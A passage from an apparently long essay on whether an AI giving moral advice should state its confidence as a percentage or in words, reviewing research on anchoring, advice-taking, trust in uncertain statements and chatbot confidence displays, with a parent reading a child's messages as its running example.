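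(52 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 12/30 = 0.4

A weight of 0 means the parent ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure. Here, the parent moved 40% of the way.

The formula doesn't show whether 0.4 is too much. If the parent and the AI were estimating something measurable, such as a distance, and their errors were unbiased and independent, the ideal weight would be

(variance of the parent's errors) / (variance of the parent's errors + variance of the AI's errors)

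A weight of 0.4 would then be right if the AI's errors had 1.5 times the variance of the parent's, but nobody can measure either variance for a moral question.

An experiment could still separate some of the anchoring from the reasonable updating. Suppose a group of parents all start at 40%. Half of them hear that the AI's answer is 70%, and the other half roll dice that come up 70 and say whether the right figure is higher or lower. If the first group ends at 52% on average and the second at 46%, about 6 points of the first group's 12-point rise may have nothing to do with trust in the AI. This is only a rough estimate, because Schley and Weingarten found that random numbers shift answers less than other numbers do, and the effects of anchoring and reasonable updating may not simply add up.

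The formula also fails when the parent already agrees with the AI. If the parent starts at 70% and hears 70%, the denominator is zero. Yet agreement can be a good reason to become more confident. If both began with even odds and reached 70% from independent evidence, the combined odds would be (7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, a probability of about 84%. But the parent and the AI would probably rely on many of the same arguments, so the right increase would be smaller.

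### The same calculation for "probably"

When the AI says "probably wrong", there is no number to put into the formula. A researcher could use the AI's intended 70%, but the parent may have understood something else. Suppose the parent again moves from 40% to 52%.

| What the parent thought "probably" meant | Weight of advice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.3 |

So the same change of opinion could mean that the parent overshot the advice or largely discounted it. Asking the parent what "probably" meant would help, but answering "about 80%" would give them a number to anchor on.

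The word "probably" could shift people more than the number does if they take it to mean more than 70%. The Leeds students took it to mean about 80% on average in criticisms and impositions. A parent who started at 40%, read the word that way and gave the advice a weight of 0.4 would move to 56%, compared with 52% after hearing "70%". The number would shift this parent further only if anchoring added more than 4 points.

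Comparing parents who hear the same verdict in different formats would avoid these weights. Researchers should also ask the parents whether they would read the messages, because people who have just heard a percentage can easily repeat it as their own opinion.

### Do words anchor too?

If anchoring works by bringing reasons to mind, a word should also anchor judgement. A parent who considers whether the act really is "probably wrong" will think of reasons why it might be, just as they would with "70%". But if anchoring comes only from having a number in mind, "probably" should not anchor them.

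Englich describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Legal professionals sentenced a man after a courtroom spectator had shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Their sentences were longer after the first shout. Bystranowski and colleagues list two results from this research, a large effect of 0.92 and a small one of 0.16 that could be due to chance. The experiment can't show the effect of "Set him free!", which contains no number, by itself because it was compared with a shout that included one.

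Words for uncertainty affect moral judgement. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, people are less inclined to accept a harmful act for the greater good when its outcomes "might" happen than when they "will", though this may just be a sensible response to worse odds. A chatbot's moral verdict can also change people's opinions without including a number.

A number might still affect the parent's judgement differently from a word. "Probably wrong" shows which side the AI favours, while "70%" also gives a point on the scale. A parent who was already 90% sure that reading the messages was wrong might take "probably wrong" as agreement and not change their view, but become less sure after hearing "70%". A parent who was 40% sure would have a reason to become more sure in both cases. An experiment that measured only the average change could miss this difference, because the increases and decreases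 would partly cancel out. Nobody seems to have compared "75%" with "probably" as anchors for a moral judgement.

### Asking for the parent's view first

An AI could ask "How wrong does this seem to you?" before giving its own answer. The parent would then have their own view to compare with the 70%, and that view might have more influence because it came first. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, people who saw both a high and a low anchor gave answers between those of people who saw only one, but the anchor they saw first had a disproportionate influence.

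Englich reports a similar result from the courtroom. In the shoplifting case, whether the prosecutor demanded three or nine months affected sentences when the prosecutor spoke first, but not when the defence had already asked for one month. The legal studies in the meta-analysis are less encouraging. Across them, a second number weakened anchoring in comparisons with a group that saw no anchor, but not in comparisons between high and low anchors.

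In all these studies, the competing number came from someone else, whereas the parent's would be their own. Research on the weight of advice can't easily test the effect of having one's own number, because researchers must ask every participant for an initial opinion and so have no comparison group that didn't give one.

Asking first could also anchor the parent on their own first impression instead of the AI's number. A parent who has just typed "not very wrong" may defend that answer against a good objection. The AI could reduce this risk by asking the parent for reasons on both sides rather than a verdict. If anchors work by making some reasons easier to recall than others, this would also address the cause more directly.

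## Do numbers carry more authority than words?

People usually have good reason to trust numbers from thermometers and opinion polls. An AI that says "70% likely wrong" hasn't measured anything, but its answer looks a little like a measurement. Someone might give it extra weight for that reason, even if they would also have taken "probably wrong" to mean 70%. This differs from anchoring, because a number has authority only if people believe it is based on something, while a dice roll can anchor people who know it is random.

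Intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers make a judgment look more rigorous than it is. A 2007 American intelligence estimate avoided exact figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this the "illusions of rigor" argument and derive three predictions from it: people who see percentages will be more willing to act on incomplete information, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, and be less interested in finding out more before they decide.

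### Exact figures sound confident

The best support for the worry comes from research by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer on exact and round figures. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants thought people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" were more confident than people who said "2,600 miles". In a second study, 163 people guessed the prices of items after hearing suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from members of an audience. When choosing advisers for later rounds, they preferred audience members who had given more precise figures. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans could use false precision to seem like experts.

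There is some reason for this preference. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that people were more confident in them. Precision also gave information that people's confidence ratings did not, because people tend to round when they are unsure. If an AI always gave two exact digits, however unsettled its view, a parent who expected it to round as people do would think it was more confident than it was.

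But the price game compared two numbers, "$60" and "$63". It gives an AI a reason to say "about 70%" instead of "73%", but little reason to choose or avoid "probably". The game also involved estimating a quantity, and someone who gives an exact estimate of a quantity sounds sure of it. "73% likely wrong" is exact about how unsure the AI is. A parent might conclude that the AI had worked out its doubts with great care without becoming any surer that the act is wrong.

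Mentioning confidence can make a claim sound weaker. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) compared plain statements with statements that the speaker called certain, in nine studies with 2,784 participants. People often trusted the plain statements more. In the first study, 58% thought that a man who simply stated a driving distance seemed more confident than one who said he was certain of it. One explanation is that people say they are certain only when the matter is open to dispute. If so, a plain "it's wrong" could sound more authoritative than any answer that states a confidence, in words or in numbers.

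Teigen and Juanchich also found that people considered "it is certain" more accurate than "I am certain". Impersonal phrases seem to describe facts about the world, while personal ones describe the speaker's state of mind. If the same is true of percentages, "there is a 70% chance that this is wrong" would sound more like a measurement than "I'm about 70% sure that this is wrong". An AI could then use the personal phrasing to give a number with less of the authority of a measurement. However, the nine studies were about the word "certain", not percentages. The paper also cites research in which listeners gave more weight to personal statements, mainly when they came from experts.

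### Percentages and a hostage rescue

Friedman and colleagues tested their three predictions on 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers, and on members of the public. Participants read about proposed missions, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. One group saw the analysts' estimates in words and the other in percentages. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the mission and for waiting for more information.

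All three predictions failed. Members of the public supported the missions an average of 0.45 points less when they saw percentages instead of words. In the larger group of officials, the average difference was only 0.10 points and could have been due to chance. A separate group of 199 officials read only a version of the hostage scenario with middling odds. Their support for the raid averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, and their support for waiting averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages.

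This is good evidence that percentages do not make people reckless, but the two versions may not have conveyed the same odds. The researchers chose percentages near the middle of the range they had assigned to each word. They also list the values people typically give these words, according to an older review.

| Outcome in the hostage scenario | Words | Percentage | Typical reading of the words |
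|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the raid saves them | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| American soldiers are hurt or killed | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians are hurt or killed | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

The chance of a successful rescue is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, in the version with percentages. For a typical reader of the words, it would be 0.69 × 0.85, or about 59%, and the danger to civilians would be less than half as great. So people who saw percentages may have been more cautious simply because the raid sounded worse. The difference may have been smaller in practice, because participants who read the words also saw them arranged on a scale of seven terms.

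The scenarios also told every participant that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment therefore shows only that percentages did not create an illusion of rigour in people who had just been warned of these limits. A parent who reads "70% likely wrong" may get no such warning, although an AI could easily add one.

People did make worse estimates when they had to give them in numbers. In a second experiment, participants estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, either in percentages or by choosing from seven terms. The estimates in percentages were more extreme. Among the officials, the average distance from 50% was 26 points with percentages and 19 with words. Percentages also increased the average error by 14% among the officials and 11% among the public, mostly because of the least accurate participants. An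 AI that asks the parent for their view before giving its verdict might therefore do better to ask for it in words.

### Admitting doubt in words and in figures

If numbers have authority of their own, a speaker who admits to being unsure should also lose less trust by doing so in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found some evidence of this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

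The table shows the pooled effects from all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

| What changed | Adding a numerical range | Adding a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Expressing doubt in words therefore reduced trust in the figure more than three times as much as expressing it in numbers. People's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration statistics, which makes it a little more plausible that the pattern would hold for a divisive moral question. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made it seem slightly more uncertain but did not affect trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics,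 on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics in a larger survey experiment with 10,519 people. The ranges reduced trust in the figures slightly or not at all, and did not affect trust in their source.

The range limits how far off the figure could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything, so it might be sensible to trust the range more. But the second experiment suggests that people weren't paying much attention to the limits. Van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width had no statistically significant effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. The researchers suggest that people may not have known what counts as a wide range for unemployment. If so, at least part of the reassurance came from seeing numbers, regardless of their values.

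When an AI calls an act "70% likely wrong", it expresses its doubt through the number itself, and there is no central figure for a range to surround. Research on advice is closer to this case. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 participants across 11 studies forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another.

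So people accepted some expressions of doubt, in both words and numbers, and penalised others. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports the one exception, which is that people disliked it when advisers who seemed confident added "probably". This complicates the parent's case, because an AI that explains its verdict fluently and then concludes "probably wrong" might get the same reaction. It might avoid this by saying "more likely wrong than not" instead.

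Expressing uncertainty in numbers can even make advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked people to choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of their studies, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast if it came with a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true value), though not all of these differences were statistically significant. The preference may be reasonable, since an interval provides more information than a single figure.

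### After the forecast comes true or fails

The format of a forecast can affect how credible people find the forecaster once they know the outcome. In earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, participants heard about forecasters who had given a low probability to something that then happened. Participants found these forecasters more credible if the forecast had been a number than if it had been "unlikely". The format made no significant difference before participants knew the outcome.

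Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, suspected that this finding was incomplete, because the forecasts had always failed. They asked 258 people in one experiment, and another 601 in a second, to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said that the price was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave a matching percentage (20% or 70% in the first experiment, 25% or 75% in the second). Participants imagined acting on the forecast and then learned whether the price had risen.

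| Forecast | What happened | More credible format | Size of the advantage in the two experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | The price rose | Number | 0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations |
| Low probability | The price fell | Word | 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations |
| High probability | The price rose or fell | Neither | No significant difference |

Numbers did not come out ahead in every row, so they don't always have more authority. Collins and Mandel explain the pattern by directionality. "Unlikely to rise" suggests that the client should not buy, so the adviser gets the credit if the price falls and the blame if it rises. "A 20% chance" of a rise is less clear about what to do. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both point towards buying. In the second experiment, people thought numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than a recommendation. They thought words conveyed a recommendation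 more clearly than the probability, though only marginally so when the probability was high.

These results suggest that using words or numbers would make little difference to the AI's credibility when it gives a moral verdict at 70%. The choice could matter more for the facts behind the verdict. If the AI says that the child is "unlikely" to find out and the child does, the parent would probably be less forgiving than if the AI had said "a 20% chance", although the two forecasts are equally good.

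The parent might also judge a moral verdict by what happens afterwards. In the second experiment, people's opinions of the adviser depended mainly on whether a recommendation that the forecast clearly implied had turned out well. Once the researchers took this into account, how far the forecast probability was from the outcome made almost no difference. A parent who leaves the phone alone because of the AI's answer, and later learns that a stranger had been messaging the child, may blame the AI whether it said "70% likely wrong" or "probably wrong".

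### Advice on the footbridge

In all these studies, the advice was about facts or forecasts. On moral questions, a chatbot can change people's minds without stating any confidence at all. In an online experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave people a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge to block it, killing the stranger. Before deciding whether pushing the stranger was right, each participant read a short transcript in which someone asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five.

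The answer came from real exchanges with ChatGPT in December 2022, when it argued for either side depending on the question's wording. The researchers varied three things: whether the answer supported or opposed the sacrifice, whether it included ChatGPT's argument or only the verdict, and whether participants thought it came from ChatGPT or from "a moral advisor". This made eight groups, with a total of 1,269 people.

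| Source and type of advice | Approved of pushing when the advice was for it | Approved when the advice was against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The recommendation people received had a very large effect on their approval. Among people who received the same recommendation, approval did not differ significantly with its supposed source or with whether reasons were given. The smaller differences for ChatGPT mean that the source may still matter somewhat.

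Participants also rated the adviser's moral authority and the plausibility of the advice from 0 to 6. These are the averages for those who followed the advice.

| Source and type of advice | Moral authority | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 2.29 | 3.49 |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 3.19 | 3.79 |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 2.83 | 3.13 |

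Participants considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority than the moral adviser, but they found the same words more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written them. Krügel and colleagues think that people want a way out of a painful dilemma, accept any advice that offers one, and justify this to themselves afterwards. If they can't point to the adviser's authority, they point to the plausibility of the advice. This explanation fits the ratings but remains speculative, because participants gave those ratings only after making their decision.

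Whatever the explanation, people followed an adviser whose moral authority they rated below the middle of the scale. The trust ratings in the studies of doubt may therefore be a poor guide to how much an adviser influences people. A parent could sincerely say they don't regard a chatbot as an authority on parenting and still change their mind after it answers "wrong".

The effect on a real parent would probably be smaller. The researchers chose this dilemma because advice had a surprisingly strong effect on it in earlier research. They also counted only people who could correctly recall the advice and who gave it, which excluded many who had barely read it. Every participant received advice, so the 54 points are the difference between people given opposite verdicts and don't show how far either verdict moved people from their own view. A parent would also know the child involved, while the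 participants did not know the stranger on the bridge.

### When the machine gives reasons

A smaller study, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), found that reasons do matter. It had 165 people in Russia answer 18 moral dilemmas. A control group heard no other answers. Another group first heard answers from six people on a video call, who were really working for the researchers. Two more groups heard what they thought was an AI but was actually recordings in a robotic voice. For one of these groups, the supposed AI gave only its choice. For the other, it added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. In 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers deliberately used answers that most people would reject.

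Participants agreed with the AI 0.80 standard deviations more when it gave reasons. Its influence then did not differ significantly from that of the six people, but the AI that gave no reasons had 0.83 standard deviations less influence than they did. In 56% of their answers, participants on the video call wrote down something different from what they had just said aloud. This happened in under 3% of answers in either AI group, so people who agreed with the AI seem to have meant it.

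This conflicts with the footbridge experiment, where bare verdicts were as effective as argued ones. Unpopular answers alone can't explain the conflict, because most people oppose pushing the stranger, yet 77% approved after ChatGPT's bare advice to do so. Repetition might explain it. Someone who hears one unexpected verdict may think the adviser has noticed something they missed, but after several without reasons, they may decide that the adviser is faulty. In interviews, some people who had heard the AI's bare verdicts suggested that it needed more training.

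In the interviews, one participant dismissed the AI that gave no reasons as a "soulless machine that mathematically calculates" how many people to save. Participants who heard reasons were more likely to describe the AI as well informed about ethics, though some still thought it lacked empathy. If appearing to calculate makes a machine seem less fit to judge moral questions, giving a percentage could reduce the AI's authority. The evidence is one remark about an AI that gave no percentages, but it is a reason not to assume that numbers carry the same authority in moral advice as in finance.

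### Percentages that really count something

Percentages influence moral judgements when they report what other people think. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) used 135 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Three groups then saw percentages and rows of coloured figures summarising the forum's 54,827 verdicts on these dilemmas. One group saw what share of users agreed and disagreed with them, another saw what share of the users on each side had sounded certain, and the third saw both. A control group saw neither. Everyone then judged each dilemma again.

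| What participants saw | Changed their verdict or became less confident | Became more confident |
|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How many people disagreed | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column leaves out people who already had the highest possible confidence. None of the summaries included an argument. Among people who saw only how many others disagreed, 27.3% of those in the minority weakened their view, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority.

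The group that saw only certainty is more relevant to how an AI should state its confidence. In that group, 18.5% of participants weakened their view when the other side was more certain than their own, compared with 5.3% when their own side was at least as certain. Which situation participants faced depended on the dilemma and their first verdict, not on random assignment. Still, the difference suggests that confidence can influence moral judgement even without reasons.

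Most participants changed neither their verdict nor their confidence, so the effects look modest compared with those in the footbridge dilemma. The study also had no group that read "most people disagree with you" or "the other side sounds very sure", so it can't show whether the percentages persuaded people more than words would have.

Chen and colleagues counted thousands of verdicts to get their percentages, so it is reasonable to give those percentages some weight. A parent who mistakes the AI's 70% for the result of a poll would give it authority that only a poll could justify. The parent is less likely to make that mistake if the AI says "probably wrong."

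### The share that belongs to the number

On this evidence, most of the authority of "70% likely wrong" probably comes from the word "wrong". A verdict alone produced a difference of more than 50 points in the footbridge dilemma. Numbers gave financial advisers no advantage at around 70%, and did not make officials more willing to act. Numbers did have clear advantages over vague statements of doubt, and exact numbers over round ones, but those results concern prices and statistics, which have correct figures.

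None of these experiments measured both influences on the same moral question. To do so, researchers could ask one group of parents for their opinion without any advice, and give two other groups the same verdict in words or as a percentage. They would first have to find out what percentage parents think the words mean. If parents read "probably" in a criticism as the Leeds students did, a fair test would compare "probably wrong" with "80% likely wrong".

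Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of parents think secret reading is wrong when they get no advice, 65% do after "probably wrong", and 68% do after "80% likely wrong". Then 15 points of the 18-point increase would come from the verdict and 3 from the number. If the researchers had used "70% likely wrong" instead, perhaps only 63% would have agreed. The number would then have seemed less persuasive than the word, but only because parents took "70% likely" to be less confident than "probably".

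Even the 3 points might not be entirely due to authority, because some could come from anchoring. Researchers could estimate the effect of anchoring by giving a fourth group "probably wrong" along with the number 80, drawn at random.

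## How do people respond when chatbots state confidence in different formats?

In most of the studies described so far, the advice came from people such as doctors, financial advisers and intelligence analysts. Researchers have also shown participants answers from chatbots and varied how the chatbots stated their confidence.

*When Should I Trust This* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments, which compared six ways of presenting an answer. Each of 5,151 American adults looked at a screenshot of one short exchange on a phone. The user had asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or how much of a blood-pressure drug patients usually take. Some participants saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one, such as advice to water the plant every day.

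| Format | What appeared with the answer |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Label | A line of text giving high or low confidence |
| Bubble | The same information in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% confidence |
| Sources | Icons for the sources |
| Sources with confidence wording | Icons, plus wording such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check |

Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated it again. These are the statistically significant differences between formats in the first set of ratings.

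| What participants rated | Higher-rated format | Lower-rated format | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Label | Percentage | 0.13 |
| Trust | Sources | Percentage | 0.16 |
| Overall impression | Sources | Percentage | 0.18 |
| Overall impression | Sources | Bubble | 0.20 |
| Overall impression | Label | Bubble | 0.13 |
| Enough information to judge accuracy | Sources with confidence wording | Bubble | 0.14 |

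Percentages drew the lowest trust by a small margin. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the label group would have trusted the chatbot more than a random person from the percentage group about 54% of the time. Percentages also did not differ significantly from no indicator. The label and the bubble gave the same information in different layouts, but the impressions they made differed about as much as trust did between labels and percentages.

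The difference in trust may be partly because people read the formats as different levels of confidence. Many people could take "high confidence" to mean more than 85%, in which case they would trust the label more because it implied higher confidence. The low percentage is also a poor guide to moral verdicts, because an AI's confidence in its own answer to a yes-or-no question shouldn't fall below 50%. A chatbot can give a dose that it thinks is only 30% likely to be right, because there are many possible doses. But if its credence that an act is wrong is 0.3, it should answer "probably not wrong", with 70% confidence.

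Even the contrast between high and low confidence had little effect. Across the four formats that expressed confidence, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The gap in ratings was not significantly larger between 85% and 30% than between the two labels. The differences may have been small because participants had no decision to make and saw only one screenshot.

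Lower trust wasn't necessarily a fault. People who saw incorrect answers still rated the answers' accuracy at 3.63 on average, well above the middle of the scale, so most of them would have done better to trust the chatbot less. Warren and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot, not whether they understood its confidence or would have acted on its answer. A parent might trust a chatbot less after reading "70% likely wrong" because the number makes it obvious that the verdict could be mistaken, which would count in favour of the number by the tests used here.

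### Liking percentages without agreeing on what they mean

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them several designs. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague, since nothing explained what they measured or how the chatbot had calculated them.

One interviewee thought a label was enough for a simple question but wanted a percentage for a question with many aspects, which would include most moral dilemmas. The interviewee also said they would want the figure to be 100% if their own health were at stake. So a preference for numbers can partly be a wish for certainty, which an honest percentage would not satisfy.

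The interviewees liked percentages more than the participants in the experiment trusted them. These results are compatible because the interviewees compared designs side by side, while each participant in the experiment saw only one. People can also prefer a format that gives them more reason to doubt the chatbot.

The interviewees disagreed about what confidence meant. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so checking it again was unnecessary. Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview.

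People could misread a moral percentage in these ways too. A parent who thinks 70% means that 70% of the answer is accurate might accept most of the AI's reasons and wonder which 30% to ignore. A parent who thinks the AI has checked its verdict would be assuming there was something to check it against. People could also make the second mistake when confidence is stated in words, since the interviewee who made it was talking about a chatbot being "very confident".

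The interviews covered eight young people, so they can show that these readings exist but not how common they are. The readings probably don't depend on the subject being factual. If anything, moral questions are more open to them, because it is less clear what "correct" means.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For relationship and family advice, 58% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident in its answer, compared with 79% for health and 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

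An interviewee suggested marking the less certain parts of an answer. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version with 18 people. Their system picks out uncertain passages in a long answer, explains the concern and suggests what to do about it. People checked answers more efficiently, and with less effort, than when they saw only confidence cues. The same approach could show whether the doubt in a moral answer is about facts or values.

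### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect reliance as well as trust. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Participants could follow the AI's links or search the internet before answering.

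| | No AI | AI without hedges | "It's not clear, but" | "I'm not sure, but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Answered correctly overall | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 40% | 48% |

The "I'm not sure" group agreed with the AI significantly less often than the group that saw no hedges, and gave significantly more correct answers. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Hedging reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance on the AI's wrong answers. People who had no AI still did best on the questions it got wrong.

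The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether a particular answer was right. The improvement must have come from what people did after seeing a hedge. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the unhedged ones. Some participants also wrote that the AI's uncertainty prompted them to open its links.

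A parent who reads "I'm not sure, but it seems wrong" can't look up the right answer in this way, but they can look up how teenagers react to snooping, ask the child's other parent, or think for longer. The drop in agreement and the extra effort could therefore both carry over to moral questions. Researchers couldn't measure in the same way whether the effort led to better verdicts.

The wording of the hedge also affected how people explained the AI's uncertainty. When asked for the reason, 21% of the "I'm not sure" group mentioned limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7% of the "It's not clear" group. The second group was more likely to mention conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). A wiser adviser might settle the matter for the parent if the problem is the AI, but might be just as unsure if the question is hard.

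These answers also bear on whether people expect tact from a machine, which would affect how they read "possibly wrong". Most participants thought the AI hedged because it had some difficulty answering. A few thought it was trying to seem human, protect its credibility or avoid liability, but Kim and colleagues do not report politeness towards the user as an explanation. That makes it less likely that people adjust much for tact, although an AI has little reason to be tactful when answering a yes-or-no medical question, compared with telling a parent that they are doing something wrong.

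People who saw "I'm not sure" were less inclined to use the AI in future, but they did not rate its competence, goodwill and honesty significantly lower. Whether a study finds that hedging damages trust could therefore depend on which of these two kinds of trust it measures.

### More confidence without better judgement

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people understand an AI's confidence in two ways. They compared people's confidence in an answer with how often such answers were right, and they measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call discrimination.

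Across the main experiments, 301 people read three language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers had extracted as a probability. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, people were overconfident in the multiple-choice answers.

People were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When one of each was chosen at random, the models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only about 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

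The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence rose with each step, so they understood the order of the phrases. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The discrimination score was 54% for long explanations and 57% for bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is A", and the difference was not statistically significant.

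When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely its answers were to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So three levels of wording can convey useful information about an AI's uncertainty. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little to improve on an answer they had learned to distrust. Participants also never saw the probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether "46%" would have worked better than "not sure".

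Some of this method would work on moral questions. Researchers could ask parents how confident the AI seems and compare their estimates with the AI's intended credence. They could also lengthen an explanation without adding any reasons and see whether "probably wrong" then sounds more confident. They could not score how well parents tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, because they have no list of which moral verdicts are correct.

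That difference matters even more for the study in which hedging helped most, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece, and an AI chose one from a set of similar pieces and placed it on a board the person could not see. The study's 210 participants took that person's place, read the AI's message and decided whether to accept the move. A fifth group, not shown below, could see the board.

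| What the AI's message contained | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original wording | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| A precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The description, with hedges where the AI had been unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

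Discrimination is the difference between the two acceptance rates. People who read the original messages showed no discrimination, although they rated the AI's apparent confidence at 86 out of 100. When the messages had well-placed hedges, people discriminated about as well as those who could see the AI's board.

In one hedged group, the researchers placed the hedges themselves, using their knowledge of which moves were wrong. In the other, the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, which was a weak guide to its mistakes in these games. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 13 were correct. People accepted those 13 moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had no hedge. The AI sounded almost equally unsure in both groups, with average ratings of 57 and 59, but only people who saw the researchers' hedges could tell good moves from bad.

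Nobody can hedge only the mistaken moral verdicts. An AI answering the parent can rely only on its own uncertainty, and a later section discusses how that uncertainty relates to its answers. The best result in the table therefore cannot be achieved on moral questions, whether the AI expresses its doubt as a hedge or a percentage.

The precise descriptions are easier to imitate. In the puzzle study, they reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without changing how confident the AI seemed. They worked because participants could compare the piece the AI had chosen with the piece they wanted. An AI could likewise tell the parent what situation it is judging: "I'm assuming your child doesn't know you can see the messages, and that nothing has given you a particular reason to worry." The parent can check these assumptions without knowing whether the AI's verdict is right.

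### Confident and hedged moral verdicts

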